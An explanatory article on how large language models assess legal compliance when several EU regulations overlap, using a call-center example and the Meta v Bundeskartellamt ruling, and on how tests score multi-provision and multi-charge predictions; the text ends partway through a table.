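# Using Large Language Models to Find Legal Violations in Real Cases Under Several Overlapping Regulations

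## What a compliance assessment asks a language model to decide

A compliance assessment is a judgment about whether something a person or organization did, or plans to do, obeys the law. Lawyers, auditors and regulators have long made these assessments by hand, and now they also use large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a description of the conduct, often with passages of law, and returns a compliance verdict, usually "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable".

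Regulators use such systems mainly to decide where to look. According to DRCF (2026), a forum of four British regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority runs AI agents that go through online purchases as a customer would and look for possible breaches of consumer law, such as mandatory fees that appear only at checkout. This work helped the authority open investigations into eight businesses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) piloted models that look for needless obstacles on firms' websites, and found that people still had to check the results. Compliance Week reported that the FCA also plans to use generative AI to review documents that firms send in. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro compare the prospectuses of ten large European banks with capital rules and list the differences for supervisors to review.

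Companies use language models to check their own conduct. Compliance Week's *AI use cases in compliance* (2026) mentions internal compliance chatbots and early identification of risks. AI developers can also use one model to judge whether another model's response breaks a named law, as the system in *CourtGuard* (2026) does.

### The steps of an assessment

In an invented case, a company runs a call center in Lisbon. Its software analyzes employees' voices during calls and scores how irritated each employee sounds, and managers use the scores to set bonuses. Every employee had to sign a form agreeing to this before starting work. The company relies on that form alone as its legal ground for handling the recordings.

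The assessor first establishes the facts, which can be extensive for an AI system. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, list data governance, human oversight and accuracy among the things an automated inspector would need to know about, along with the system's intended use, which determines which rules apply. They warn that an incomplete description can make an unlawful system look lawful. At the call center, for example, the assessor could not tell what the scoring was for without knowing that scores were linked to bonuses.

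The next step is to search for provisions. A provision is one identifiable rule within a law, such as a single article or paragraph. Two European Union regulations cover the call center. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, governs how organizations collect and use personal data. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI systems and bans some uses. *Safety Compliance* (2025) lists maximum fines of 4% of worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR, and €35 million or 7% of turnover under the AI Act. Regulations overlap when the same conduct meets the conditions of two or more of them, as it does here. A full assessment of the call center would cover many provisions, but two are enough to show the method. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. Article 6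 of the GDPR makes the use of personal data lawful only on one of several listed grounds, including consent.

The assessor then tests each condition and each exception. The software is an AI system, it infers emotions, and the people it scores are at work, so every condition of the AI Act ban holds. Setting bonuses is neither a medical nor a safety purpose, so the exception does not apply. Article 6 of the GDPR, by contrast, requires only one of its grounds to hold. The company relies only on consent, which must be freely given, and a person who has to sign to get the job has little freedom to refuse.

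This difference between "all of these" and "any of these" is easy to lose when a model gives one overall answer. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the questions to the model separately. For the GDPR, the model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each article or paragraph, and fixed rules combine the answers. A case falls within a regulation's scope if it meets any one of the scope tests and no exemption applies, but it must satisfy all of the general principles.

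The fourth step is a verdict on each provision. Conduct is a violation if it meets all the conditions of a prohibition, or fails a duty, and no exception applies. The call center commits two violations. A verdict of "not applicable" covers only the provision being assessed, and other rules may still restrict the conduct. If the software scored only the customers, the workplace ban would not apply, but the company would still need a legal ground for processing their voices. Some systems use other labels, such as "compliant", "borderline" and "violation" in the *CourtGuard* prompt, where "borderline" is for ambiguous cases that need closer legal interpretation.

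A verdict of "prohibited" is of limited use on its own to whoever has to fix the system. Marino and Lane want the output to name the breached provision and identify the defective part of the system. At the call center, a truly voluntary consent form might fix the GDPR violation but would not fix the AI Act violation.

Last, the assessor combines the verdicts. One violation makes the conduct unlawful, whatever the other provisions allow. This step is harder when one provision permits what another forbids. Lawyers then apply priority rules, such as the rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one. Li and colleagues build an order of precedence into their system for provisions of the same regulation, but they do not address conflicts between regulations.

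### Court predictions, legal questions and findings

Deciding whether the call center broke the law is a different task from predicting what a court would do about it, which researchers call judgment prediction. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) defines judgment prediction as predicting the law article, the charge and the prison term from a description of the facts. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), which covers Indian cases, prompts a model to predict whether the court will uphold or dismiss an appeal.

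A court's decision depends on more than the conduct. An employee of the call center might settle, miss a deadline or fail to prove that the software was running. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) notes that datasets of judgments omit the many disputes that settled, and that many studies give the model material that exists only once the court has decided, such as the court's own account of the facts. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and Mcbride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% actually predict court decisions.

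Assessing compliance overlaps with predicting court decisions. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law in 1897 as a prediction of what courts will do, and on that view every compliance assessment is a forecast. The two tasks are also similar in practice. The survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) describes predicting charges and law articles as a multi-label task, in which several answers can be correct at once. Naming every provision that a company has breached is also a multi-label task.

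Unlike a compliance assessment, a question about the law can be answered without judging any conduct. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case that depended on the word's meaning. A model could correctly explain what the AI Act means by inferring emotions and still misjudge whether the call center complies.

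It also matters who says a violation occurred. An employee's complaint to the data protection authority is an allegation, which becomes a finding if the authority investigates and decides that the company broke Article 6. The company may appeal, and a court may then uphold or annul the finding. The eight British investigations are not findings, and a model's output has even less standing. Perez-Cruz and colleagues stress that a difference flagged by their procedure does not establish a breach. Even an authority's decision can remain in dispute for years. In March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator ordered the write-down of Credit Suisse bonds with a nominal value of about 16.5 billion francs, based on a reading of the contract that bondholders were still challenging in August 2026.

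How far a tester can trust the reference label, the answer that the test treats as correct, depends on where the label comes from. If it comes from a complaint, the test may mark a model wrong for clearing a company that did nothing unlawful. A label based on a first decision can become outdated if that decision is changed on appeal. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) raises the same difficulty for court predictions, where "outcome" may mean the first ruling or the result after every appeal.

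### Ways of using a model

The simplest way to get a compliance assessment from a language model is direct prompting, in which the user gives the model the facts and the question and takes its answer. A common variant, few-shot prompting, adds a few solved examples to the prompt.

In step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought prompting, the user tells the model to work through the problem before answering. Developers train newer "reasoning models" to do this without being told. The benefit depends on the task. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, Vaddi (2026) compared prompting methods on nine small or inexpensive models. Step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5% when the models judged whether a contract clause supported a statement, but lowered it from 53.7% to 37.7% when they had to pick a case's legal holding from five options. Vaddi attributes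 the drop to long-winded reasoning that interfered with choosing an answer, so it may reflect the format more than the models' grasp of law.

Retrieval means searching a body of law for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. The model can then work from the actual text instead of from memory, though an irrelevant passage can mislead it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, through further training on examples of the task. Li and colleagues compared these methods on 600 synthetic cases under the AI Act:

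| Model and method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct prompting | 74.8% |
| GPT-5, with retrieval | 80.3% |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 84.8% |
| o3-mini, with retrieval | 77.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B, direct prompting | 70.5% |
| The same small model after fine-tuning | 84.3% |

Retrieval helped one model and hurt the other. After fine-tuning, a small model outperformed GPT-5, but its training and test cases came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on other kinds of cases.

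Several models can also vote on a verdict, with the majority deciding. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain is usually smaller because models trained on similar text tend to share mistakes. A related method asks one model the same question several times. Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran each comparison five times and obtained 193 distinct differences between rules and prospectuses, of which 79 appeared in at least four runs. A difference that recurs may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes systems that instead divide the work, with separate agents to extract the legal theory, analyze the facts and combine the two.

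Many published experiments tested models much weaker than those of late 2026. Vaddi tested models with three to nine billion active parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), which tested those two and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, among others, reports that even the best model scored below 80% on the AI Act's chapter on prohibited practices, which contains the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace. Current systems may score higher. Some difficulties will remain even for stronger models, because no model can read a fact that the description leaves out.

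### How tests score the answers

Suppose a model assesses ten companies, and the call center is case 1. In the table, E stands for the ban on inferring emotions at work and L for the requirement of a legal ground.

| Case | Provisions violated | Violations the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E and L | E |
| 2 | L | L |
| 3 | E | L |
| 4 | L | none |
| 5 | E and L | none |
| 6 | none | L |
| 7 | none | none |
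| 8 | none | none |
| 9 | none | none |
| 10 | none | none |

The first calculation covers only whether the model calls each case prohibited. The model calls four cases prohibited and is right about three of them (cases 1, 2 and 3). Its precision, the share of its reported violations that are real, is therefore 3/4, or 75%. Five cases contain a violation, so its detection rate, also called recall, is 3/5, or 60%. Either number alone is easy to inflate. For example, a model that called all ten cases prohibited would have a detection rate of 100% but a precision of only 50%.

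The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which lies nearer the lower value:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%.

The model calls six cases permitted and is right about four, out of five that really are, so the same calculation gives an F1 of about 73% for permitted cases. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted equally, and comes to about 70%. Macro-F1 matters most when most cases in a test have the same verdict. Of the 628 GDPR cases that Li and colleagues used, 478 are labeled "prohibited" and the rest "permitted". A program that always answered "prohibited" would be right 76% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 43%. Real models can also favor "prohibited". In *OmniCompliance-100K*, the small model Llama-3.2-3B scored 29 points higher on prohibited than on permitted cases under HIPAA,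 the American health-privacy law.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a study counts as a positive. Marino and Lane count a finding of compliance as positive, so their false positive is a missed violation. In the table above, a false positive is a false alarm (case 6).

None of the scores so far measures whether the model named the right provision. In case 3, it reported a violation of L when the company had violated E, and still got credit for detection. Exact-match accuracy is stricter because it counts only the cases in which the model names every correct charge or provision and no wrong one. Cases 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10 pass, so the score is 50%, although the model gave the right overall verdict in seven of the ten cases. The detection rate drops further when counted by provision, because the model correctly identified two of the seven violations in the ten cases.

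Exact match is easier to achieve on a single-violation test, a benchmark that builds each scenario around one known breach of one rule. It gets much harder as the number of possible combinations of violations grows. Vaddi asked models which of eleven articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, a question with 2,048 possible answers, and the best model averaged 6.3% exact match.

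## How several regulations can apply to the same facts

The call center in Lisbon broke two regulations with one practice. Provisions covering the same conduct can also relate in other ways, and the correct compliance verdict depends on the relation between them.

### Four relations between provisions

In the simplest relation, both provisions apply and the conduct breaches both, as with the voice-scoring software. Online advertising is a less obvious example. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that has applied in full since February 2024, covers online platforms and other intermediaries. Its Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing people ads based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as their religion or health. The GDPR also prohibits processing sensitive data, but with exceptions, including explicit consent. The DSA ban applies even to a platform that meets one of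 those exceptions, according to *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national data protection authorities in the EU. A platform that shows such ads without meeting any GDPR exception therefore breaches both regulations, and obtaining explicit consent first would not prevent the DSA breach.

Displacement occurs when the facts meet the conditions of two provisions but only one determines the outcome. A website that stores a tracking cookie on someone's phone is usually handling personal data, for which the GDPR offers several legal grounds. The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on privacy in electronic communications, has a narrower rule that requires consent, and this rule applies instead of the GDPR's list of grounds.

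Two provisions conflict when obeying one means breaching the other. Suppose one law requires a bank to keep customer records for five years and another requires it to delete them after two. In the third year, the bank breaks one of the laws whatever it does. Some apparent conflicts are not real, because one law allows what the other requires. Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, so a duty to keep records can be the legal ground for keeping them. The EDPB accepts that the DSA's duty to protect minors can also be a legal ground, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate, but says platforms should not use that duty alone to justify storing users' ages permanently. The obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state. If a court outside the EU orders a company to hand over European customers' data, the company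 cannot use this ground, and it faces a real conflict if no other ground applies.

Two laws can also use the same word with different meanings. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). Under the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must manage the systemic risks of their services, which include the spread of illegal content and threats to privacy. A social network that uses no general-purpose AI model can therefore create systemic risks under the DSA but not under the AI Act. A language model that retrieves the definition from the wrong regulation can reach the wrong conclusion even though it quotes a genuine legal text. Lawmakers sometimes prevent this problem with a cross-reference, as in the ePrivacy Directive, which gives "consent"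 the same meaning as in the GDPR.

None of these relations holds when a case contains several unrelated acts. Suppose the call center also sends advertising emails to people who never agreed to receive them. The emails add a violation, but an assessor could judge the emails and the voice software separately. One way to check is to delete an act from the description. Deleting the emails removes only one violation, whereas deleting the voice software removes the violations of both the AI Act and the GDPR. A benchmark that combines unrelated incidents would measure whether a model can keep track of a long list, but would reveal little about how it handles overlapping regulations.

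### Priority rules

One of the three classical legal rules for deciding which of two conflicting provisions governs is that a higher law prevails over a lower one, as a constitution does over a statute. The EDPB's *Opinion 5/2019 on the interplay between the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR* (2019) gives an example. EU countries may choose who enforces the ePrivacy Directive, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above ordinary EU legislation, requires an independent authority to supervise compliance with data protection rules. A country cannot use its freedom under the directive to avoid that requirement.

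A specific provision prevails over a general one in the situations that the specific one regulates, a rule lawyers often call *lex specialis*. A later provision also prevails over an earlier one, on the assumption that lawmakers who adopt a new rule mean to change the old one.

A law's rank and date are usually easy to look up. Deciding which of two provisions is more specific takes more judgment, because each can be narrower in a different respect. For example, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work is narrower in the technology it covers, while a national law on recording calls in call centers would be narrower in the industry it covers.

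The three rules also apply only when provisions conflict. The DSA's advertising ban is newer and narrower than the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, but it does not displace them, because a platform can obey both. A model that applies "the specific prevails over the general" without checking for a conflict might ignore the GDPR here and miss a violation.

Legal rank does little to determine which of the EU's digital regulations prevails. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to the public consultation on the DSA guidelines welcomed its confirmation that the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank and that authorities must interpret them compatibly.

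Two priority rules can conflict. The ePrivacy Directive dates from 2002 and the GDPR from 2016, so the later-over-earlier rule favors the GDPR, under which a website could argue that its "legitimate interests" justify a cookie without consent. The specific-over-general rule favors the directive, which covers storing information on people's devices and requires consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) follows the more specific law.

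An old legal maxim supports that choice by holding that a later general law does not displace an earlier specific one. Similarly, under Article 95, the GDPR adds no obligations for providers of public communications services on matters where the ePrivacy Directive already imposes specific obligations with the same objective. The maxim is only a presumption, since lawmakers can repeal a specific rule by saying so clearly. It is therefore risky to give a model one fixed order of precedence, as some research systems do for provisions within a single regulation.

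### Cookies and the limits of displacement

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to recognize the device later. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a device or reads information already there. It exempts storage that only serves to transmit a communication and storage that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. Because this is a directive, it binds websites through the national laws that implement it.

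The displacement goes only as far as the special rule does. The EDPB illustrates this with a data broker that tracks people's browsing through cookies, adds information bought from commercial partners, and builds profiles from the combined data. Different provisions govern different steps:

| Step | Which law decides | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Storing or reading the cookie | ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | Consent, unless a technical exception applies |
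| Building the profile | GDPR, Article 6 | Any one of the listed legal grounds |
| Answering a person who asks to see their data | GDPR, right of access | The ePrivacy Directive has no special rule |

A model can make two opposite mistakes with this case. If it applies only the GDPR, it may accept legitimate interests as a reason for placing the cookie. If it treats the directive as replacing the whole GDPR, it will not check whether the broker had a legal ground for the profiles.

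A test that scores only the overall verdict may miss both mistakes. EU data protection authorities have long held that tracking and profiling for behavioral advertising almost always require consent under data protection law also. A model could therefore apply the wrong provision to an advertising cookie, conclude that consent was missing, and still correctly answer "prohibited".

Displacement can also remove a duty. Without Article 95 of the GDPR, a telecom company that suffers a data breach would have to notify one authority under national ePrivacy law and another under the GDPR. Article 95 removes the second duty, so a model would be wrong to report a violation of the GDPR's notification rule.

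An authority may not have the power to enforce every provision that applies to the same facts. A data protection authority can enforce the cookie rule only if national law gives it that power. Otherwise, it may still consider a breach of that rule when judging whether the processing as a whole was lawful and fair under the GDPR, but it must base its decision on the GDPR.

### Statutes that contradict themselves

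Priority rules choose between provisions that differ in rank, scope or date, so they cannot resolve a contradiction within a single provision. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, cite *Nelson v. Salt Lake County* (1995), in which the Utah Supreme Court held that a provision with irreconcilable commands was "entirely inoperable". Neither command came from a higher or more recently enacted law, so the court could not use rank or date to choose between them.

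A statute can also be defective because a cross-reference doesn't match its description, even if no two commands conflict. Chaudhri and colleagues describe *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001), which concerned a federal law on gambling businesses run by Native American tribes. The law applied certain tax provisions to these businesses and described them as rules on reporting and withholding taxes, but the chapter it cited was about taxes on wagers. A system that follows cross-references automatically would go to that chapter without detecting the mismatch.

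Cases like *Nelson* fit the usual answer format poorly. If a provision cannot operate, conduct neither complies with it nor violates it. "Not applicable" comes closest, but that label normally means the facts fall outside the provision. A model limited to "permitted" or "prohibited" may apply whichever command it gives more weight, and the reader would not learn that the provision cannot operate.

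### *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*

In a dispute between Meta and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, data protection law and competition law applied to the same conduct. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the legal questions in July 2023.

The CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerns data that Meta collected about Facebook users' activity outside Facebook. Facebook is free to use and earns money from advertising tailored to each user. To join, people had to accept general terms under which Meta also collected data about what they did on other companies' websites and apps and on Meta's other services, such as Instagram. Meta linked this "off-Facebook data" to their Facebook accounts.

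In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Meta from making the use of Facebook in Germany conditional on this processing, and from carrying it out under those terms without users' consent. The authority relied on the German ban on abusing a dominant market position. It reasoned that the terms were a product of Meta's dominance, and that they were abusive because the processing conflicted with the values of the GDPR and was not justified under it. Meta sued, and the regional court in Düsseldorf asked the CJEU how to interpret EU law.

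#### The competition question

A breach of the GDPR does not automatically make a dominant company's conduct abusive. A competition authority has to examine all the circumstances and decide whether the company used methods that depart from normal competition and hinder it. The CJEU held that compliance or non-compliance with the GDPR can be "a vital clue" in that examination, partly because access to personal data has become an important factor in competition between digital companies.

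The data protection finding therefore serves as evidence for the competition finding. A model that applies each law separately and then lists the results would miss this connection. If it got the GDPR question wrong, it could also get the competition question wrong, even if it applied competition law correctly.

#### Who may decide

Data protection authorities are responsible for enforcing the GDPR. But the CJEU has allowed a competition authority to find that a company's terms are inconsistent with the GDPR when the authority needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance.

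The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the CJEU has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling on the GDPR, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If a data protection authority is still investigating, or if nobody has investigated and the competition authority suspects a GDPR breach, it must consult the data protection authorities. It may continue on its own if they do not object or do not reply within a reasonable time.

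The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met these duties. In late 2018 it had contacted the German federal commissioner, the Hamburg commissioner and the Irish authority. All three confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts, and none objected.

A model needs more than the content of competition law and data protection law. It also needs information on whether a data protection authority has already cleared the terms in question, because that could change the answer a competition authority has to give.

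#### The data protection questions

The CJEU first considered sensitive data, which a visit to a dating site or a political party's website can reveal even if the visitor types nothing in. The GDPR's prohibition on processing such data applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. If Meta collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. Visiting a website does not count, and neither does clicking a "Like" button, unless the user has explicitly chosen to let everyone see it.

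The processing also needed a legal ground under Article 6. Meta could rely on its contract with users only if the processing was objectively indispensable to the service they had signed up for, and mentioning it in the contract was not enough. To rely on legitimate interests, it had to pursue such an interest, need the data for it, and show that users' own interests did not outweigh it. The CJEU went through the purposes one by one:

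| Purpose | Ground considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized content | Contract | Does not appear necessary |
| Smooth use of Meta's services together | Contract | Does not appear necessary |
| Personalized advertising | Legitimate interests | No, if users have not consented |
| Network security | Legitimate interests | A legitimate interest, but the German court must check that off-Facebook data are needed |
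| Product improvement | Legitimate interests | Doubtful |
| Sharing data with the police | Legitimate interests | No in principle, but a legal obligation could justify it |
| Research for social good | Legitimate interests | No ruling, because the German court had not explained how this could apply |

That left consent, and *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reproduces the ruling on it. People can validly consent to processing by a dominant company, but its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, and the company must prove that they did.

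#### What a single yes or no leaves out

A single verdict of "prohibited" on Meta's conduct as a whole would be defensible, but it would leave out how the answers in the table differ by purpose. Meta might be able to keep using some of the data for security but need consent to use the same data for advertising. The single verdict would also leave out which law Meta broke, which determines which authority can act and what it can order.

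It also matters who reached the verdict. The CJEU interpreted the law but left several checks to the court in Düsseldorf. It came close to a finding on personalized advertising, expressed only doubt about product improvement, and declined to rule on research. Using this judgment to label every purpose a GDPR violation in a benchmark would attribute findings to the CJEU that it never made. The Bundeskartellamt's *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding* confirms that the German case could continue after the ruling, while the authority and Meta discussed how to carry out the 2019 decision.

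### Fines for linked infringements

A company's fine can depend on whether it infringed overlapping provisions or committed unrelated acts. If a company intentionally or negligently infringes several GDPR provisions through the same or linked processing operations, Article 83(3) limits the total fine to the maximum for the gravest infringement.

The GDPR has two levels of maximum fine. For companies, each is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for breaching duties such as keeping records of data processing, and €20 million or 4% for breaching basic requirements such as having a legal ground for processing.

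A company with a turnover of €1 billion might analyze voice recordings without a legal ground and keep no record of that processing. The maximum fine is €40 million for the first infringement and €20 million for the second. Because both concern the same operation, Article 83(3) of the GDPR limits the total to €40 million. If the missing records concerned an unrelated customer database, this limit would not apply and the fines could total €60 million.

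The article caps only the fine, so an authority can still find both infringements. A model that reports only the more serious one is wrong, because a cap on fines does not mean that one rule displaces the other.

Article 83(3) covers only infringements of the GDPR, so it does not apply to the call center's breach of the AI Act. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that a single AI decision can expose a company to penalties under several regulations at once. The main safeguard across different laws is *ne bis in idem*, a principle that restricts punishing someone twice for the same conduct. In 2019 the EDPB called for consistent enforcement to avoid breaching this principle when infringements of the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive are closely linked. Partly for the same reason, the EDPB asks authorities under the DSA and the GDPR to consult each other in its 2026 guidelines. In September 2026 it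 also adopted guidelines on how GDPR fines relate to authorities' other corrective powers.

### How the EU's digital laws overlap

A social network that uses AI to choose posts for each user can fall under the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act at once, although the AI Act imposes few duties on low-risk systems. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, attributes some of the tension between the AI Act and the GDPR to their different designs. The AI Act is a product safety law that also addresses individual rights, while the GDPR directly protects people's rights over their data. A well-documented AI system can therefore still use data unlawfully.

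Even similar duties may have different deadlines. Platforms can provide the information that the DSA requires about an ad after they have processed the viewer's data, but the GDPR requires companies to inform people when they collect data from them. The EDPB points out this difference, so a label attached to an ad may satisfy the DSA and still come too late for the GDPR.

A finding under one law can also create a duty under another. If a very large platform identifies systemic risks under the DSA, it will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's formal study of risky processing. Very large platforms must also offer a content recommendation option that does not use profiling. According to the EDPB, they should present this option on equal terms with the profiled one and stop collecting data for profiling while a user has it switched on. An assessor who checked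 only how the options were presented could miss data collection that continued after a user chose the option without profiling.

The AI Act sometimes allows processing that the GDPR restricts. For example, it lets developers use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The EDPB and the EDPS (the data protection supervisor for EU institutions) addressed this use in a joint opinion on proposed changes to the AI Act.

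Official guidance on these overlaps is still incomplete. The EDPB and the European Commission endorsed their first joint guidelines in October 2025, according to *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from AZOP, the Croatian data protection authority. They cover the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. The EDPB adopted the final DSA guidelines on September 17, 2026. Joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR were still in preparation in June 2026, when IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) suggested that a final version could follow by the end of the year. The EDPB and the Commission have also begun work on the overlap between competition and data protection law, which was at issue in the Meta case, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules* (2026).

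Lawmakers are changing the laws through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the part that postpones AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026. The part on data protection is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

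*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the Council's text would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The text would also state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Many developers already do this, though their legal authority to do so is disputed.

The cookie rules would change too. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that websites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure contextual advertising, which matches ads to the page instead of the person, or for capping cookies, which limit how often someone sees an ad. After a refusal, a website would have to wait four months before asking again. A model that searches for recent material on cookies may find this proposal before it finds the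 current rule. It could then wrongly clear a website that set a capping cookie without consent in December 2026, when the proposal was not yet law.

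## What happens to accuracy when a case raises several charges or issues

A model that judges individual provisions well can still make at least one mistake in many cases that involve several provisions. If it judges each provision correctly with probability p, and a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, it judges all n provisions in a case correctly with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that probability is 77% for five provisions and 60% for ten.

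### When the formula fails

In practice, one mistake often causes others. A model that misreads the call center's consent form may get every provision that depends on consent wrong in that case. Such errors are concentrated in fewer cases, so the model gets more cases entirely right than pⁿ predicts. If its errors on each provision all fell in the same cases, it would get 95% of cases entirely right, however many provisions each raised. If no case contained two errors, it would get only 75% of cases entirely right with five provisions and 50% with ten.

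The value of p can also vary between cases. A case that raises ten provisions usually has a longer description than one that raises two, and the extra material may make each judgment less accurate.

The number n includes every provision the model has to judge, breached or not, so a case with one violation can have the same n as a case with three. Accuracy on whole cases still falls as violations increase if the model misses violations more often than it raises false alarms. For example, suppose a model judges ten provisions per case, detects 85% of violations, and clears 99% of the provisions that were not breached. With one violation, it gets the whole case right with probability 0.85 × 0.99⁹, or about 78%. With three violations, the probability is 0.85³ × 0.99⁷, or about 57%.

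### Cases that the datasets left out

Much of the evidence on cases with several charges or issues comes from judgment prediction in China, where a public website provides many criminal judgments that name each charge. For years, however, many researchers trained and tested their models on simplified collections. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 datasets. Six of the Chinese ones (three versions of TOPJUDGE and three of Criminal) leave out cases with several defendants and several charges to simplify prediction.

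CAIL2018, an influential dataset of about 2.7 million Chinese criminal cases, has a similar gap. *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning* (Lyu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset kept only cases with one defendant. *MultiJustice* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as also limited to one charge per case.

These exclusions removed many real cases. Lyu and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 30% of cases have several defendants. Cases with one defendant and several charges may be much rarer. In FLA, a dataset of single-defendant cases that Cui and colleagues also reviewed, 3.56% of cases have more than one charge.

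Cases with several charges are rare, so a model can score well on a dataset that includes them even if it handles them poorly. Never naming more than one charge would lower a model's exact-match accuracy on FLA by at most 3.56 percentage points. Researchers have to report results for these cases separately to reveal the problem.

### Several charges against one defendant

Wang and colleagues made that comparison with 20,000 Chinese criminal cases, 5,000 for each of the four combinations of single or multiple defendants and single or multiple charges. They took the facts, charges and sentences from first-instance judgments dated 1998 to 2021, and masked any charge names in the facts. For each type of case, they fine-tuned models on 4,000 cases and tested them on 500 others.

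The table shows charge prediction by InternLM2, the strongest of the five models, and by Lawformer, an older model designed for long Chinese legal documents.

| Case type | InternLM2, accuracy | InternLM2, F1 | Lawformer, accuracy | Lawformer, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defendant, one charge | 84.6% | 85.3% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| One defendant, several charges | 80.2% | 91.8% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
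| Several defendants, one charge | 81.4% | 81.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Several defendants, several charges | 56.2% | 80.8% | 34.8% | 61.7% |

When one defendant faced several charges, InternLM2 had a precision of 92.1% and a detection rate of 91.6%, but an accuracy of only 80.2%. Wang and colleagues do not define "accuracy", but the gap is consistent with exact match, which counts the whole case as an error if any charge is missing or wrong.

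InternLM2's F1 score rose from 85.3% to 91.8% between the first two rows while its accuracy fell. This can happen because F1 counts each correct charge, even in a case where the model got another charge wrong. Suppose 100 cases have two charges each. A model names both correctly in 80 cases, and one correct and one wrong charge in the other 20. Its exact-match accuracy is 80%, but its F1 score is 90%, because it found 180 of the 200 true charges and 180 of the 200 charges it named are correct.

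Partial credit does not fully explain the rise, because InternLM2 also found individual charges more often when a case had several (91.6%) than when it had only one (84.8%). The single-charge and multiple-charge rows cover different cases, so the offenses in the second may have been easier to recognize. The other four models' F1 scores all fell from the first row to the second, which suggests that extra charges do not generally make each charge easier to find.

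InternLM2 seems to cope better with complex cases when measured by F1 than by exact-match accuracy. Wang and colleagues call its performance stable because its F1 score fell by only 4.5 points between the simplest and the most complex cases, but its exact-match accuracy fell by 28.4 points. F1 may matter more to someone who wants help spotting possible charges, but exact-match accuracy is more useful to someone who needs a complete and correct list.

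These results also allow a rough check of pⁿ, because the cases with several charges have two on average. If a model's chance of finding each charge equals its detection rate, its chance of finding both is that rate squared:

| Model and case type | Charges found | Squared | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, one defendant | 91.6% | 83.9% | 80.2% |
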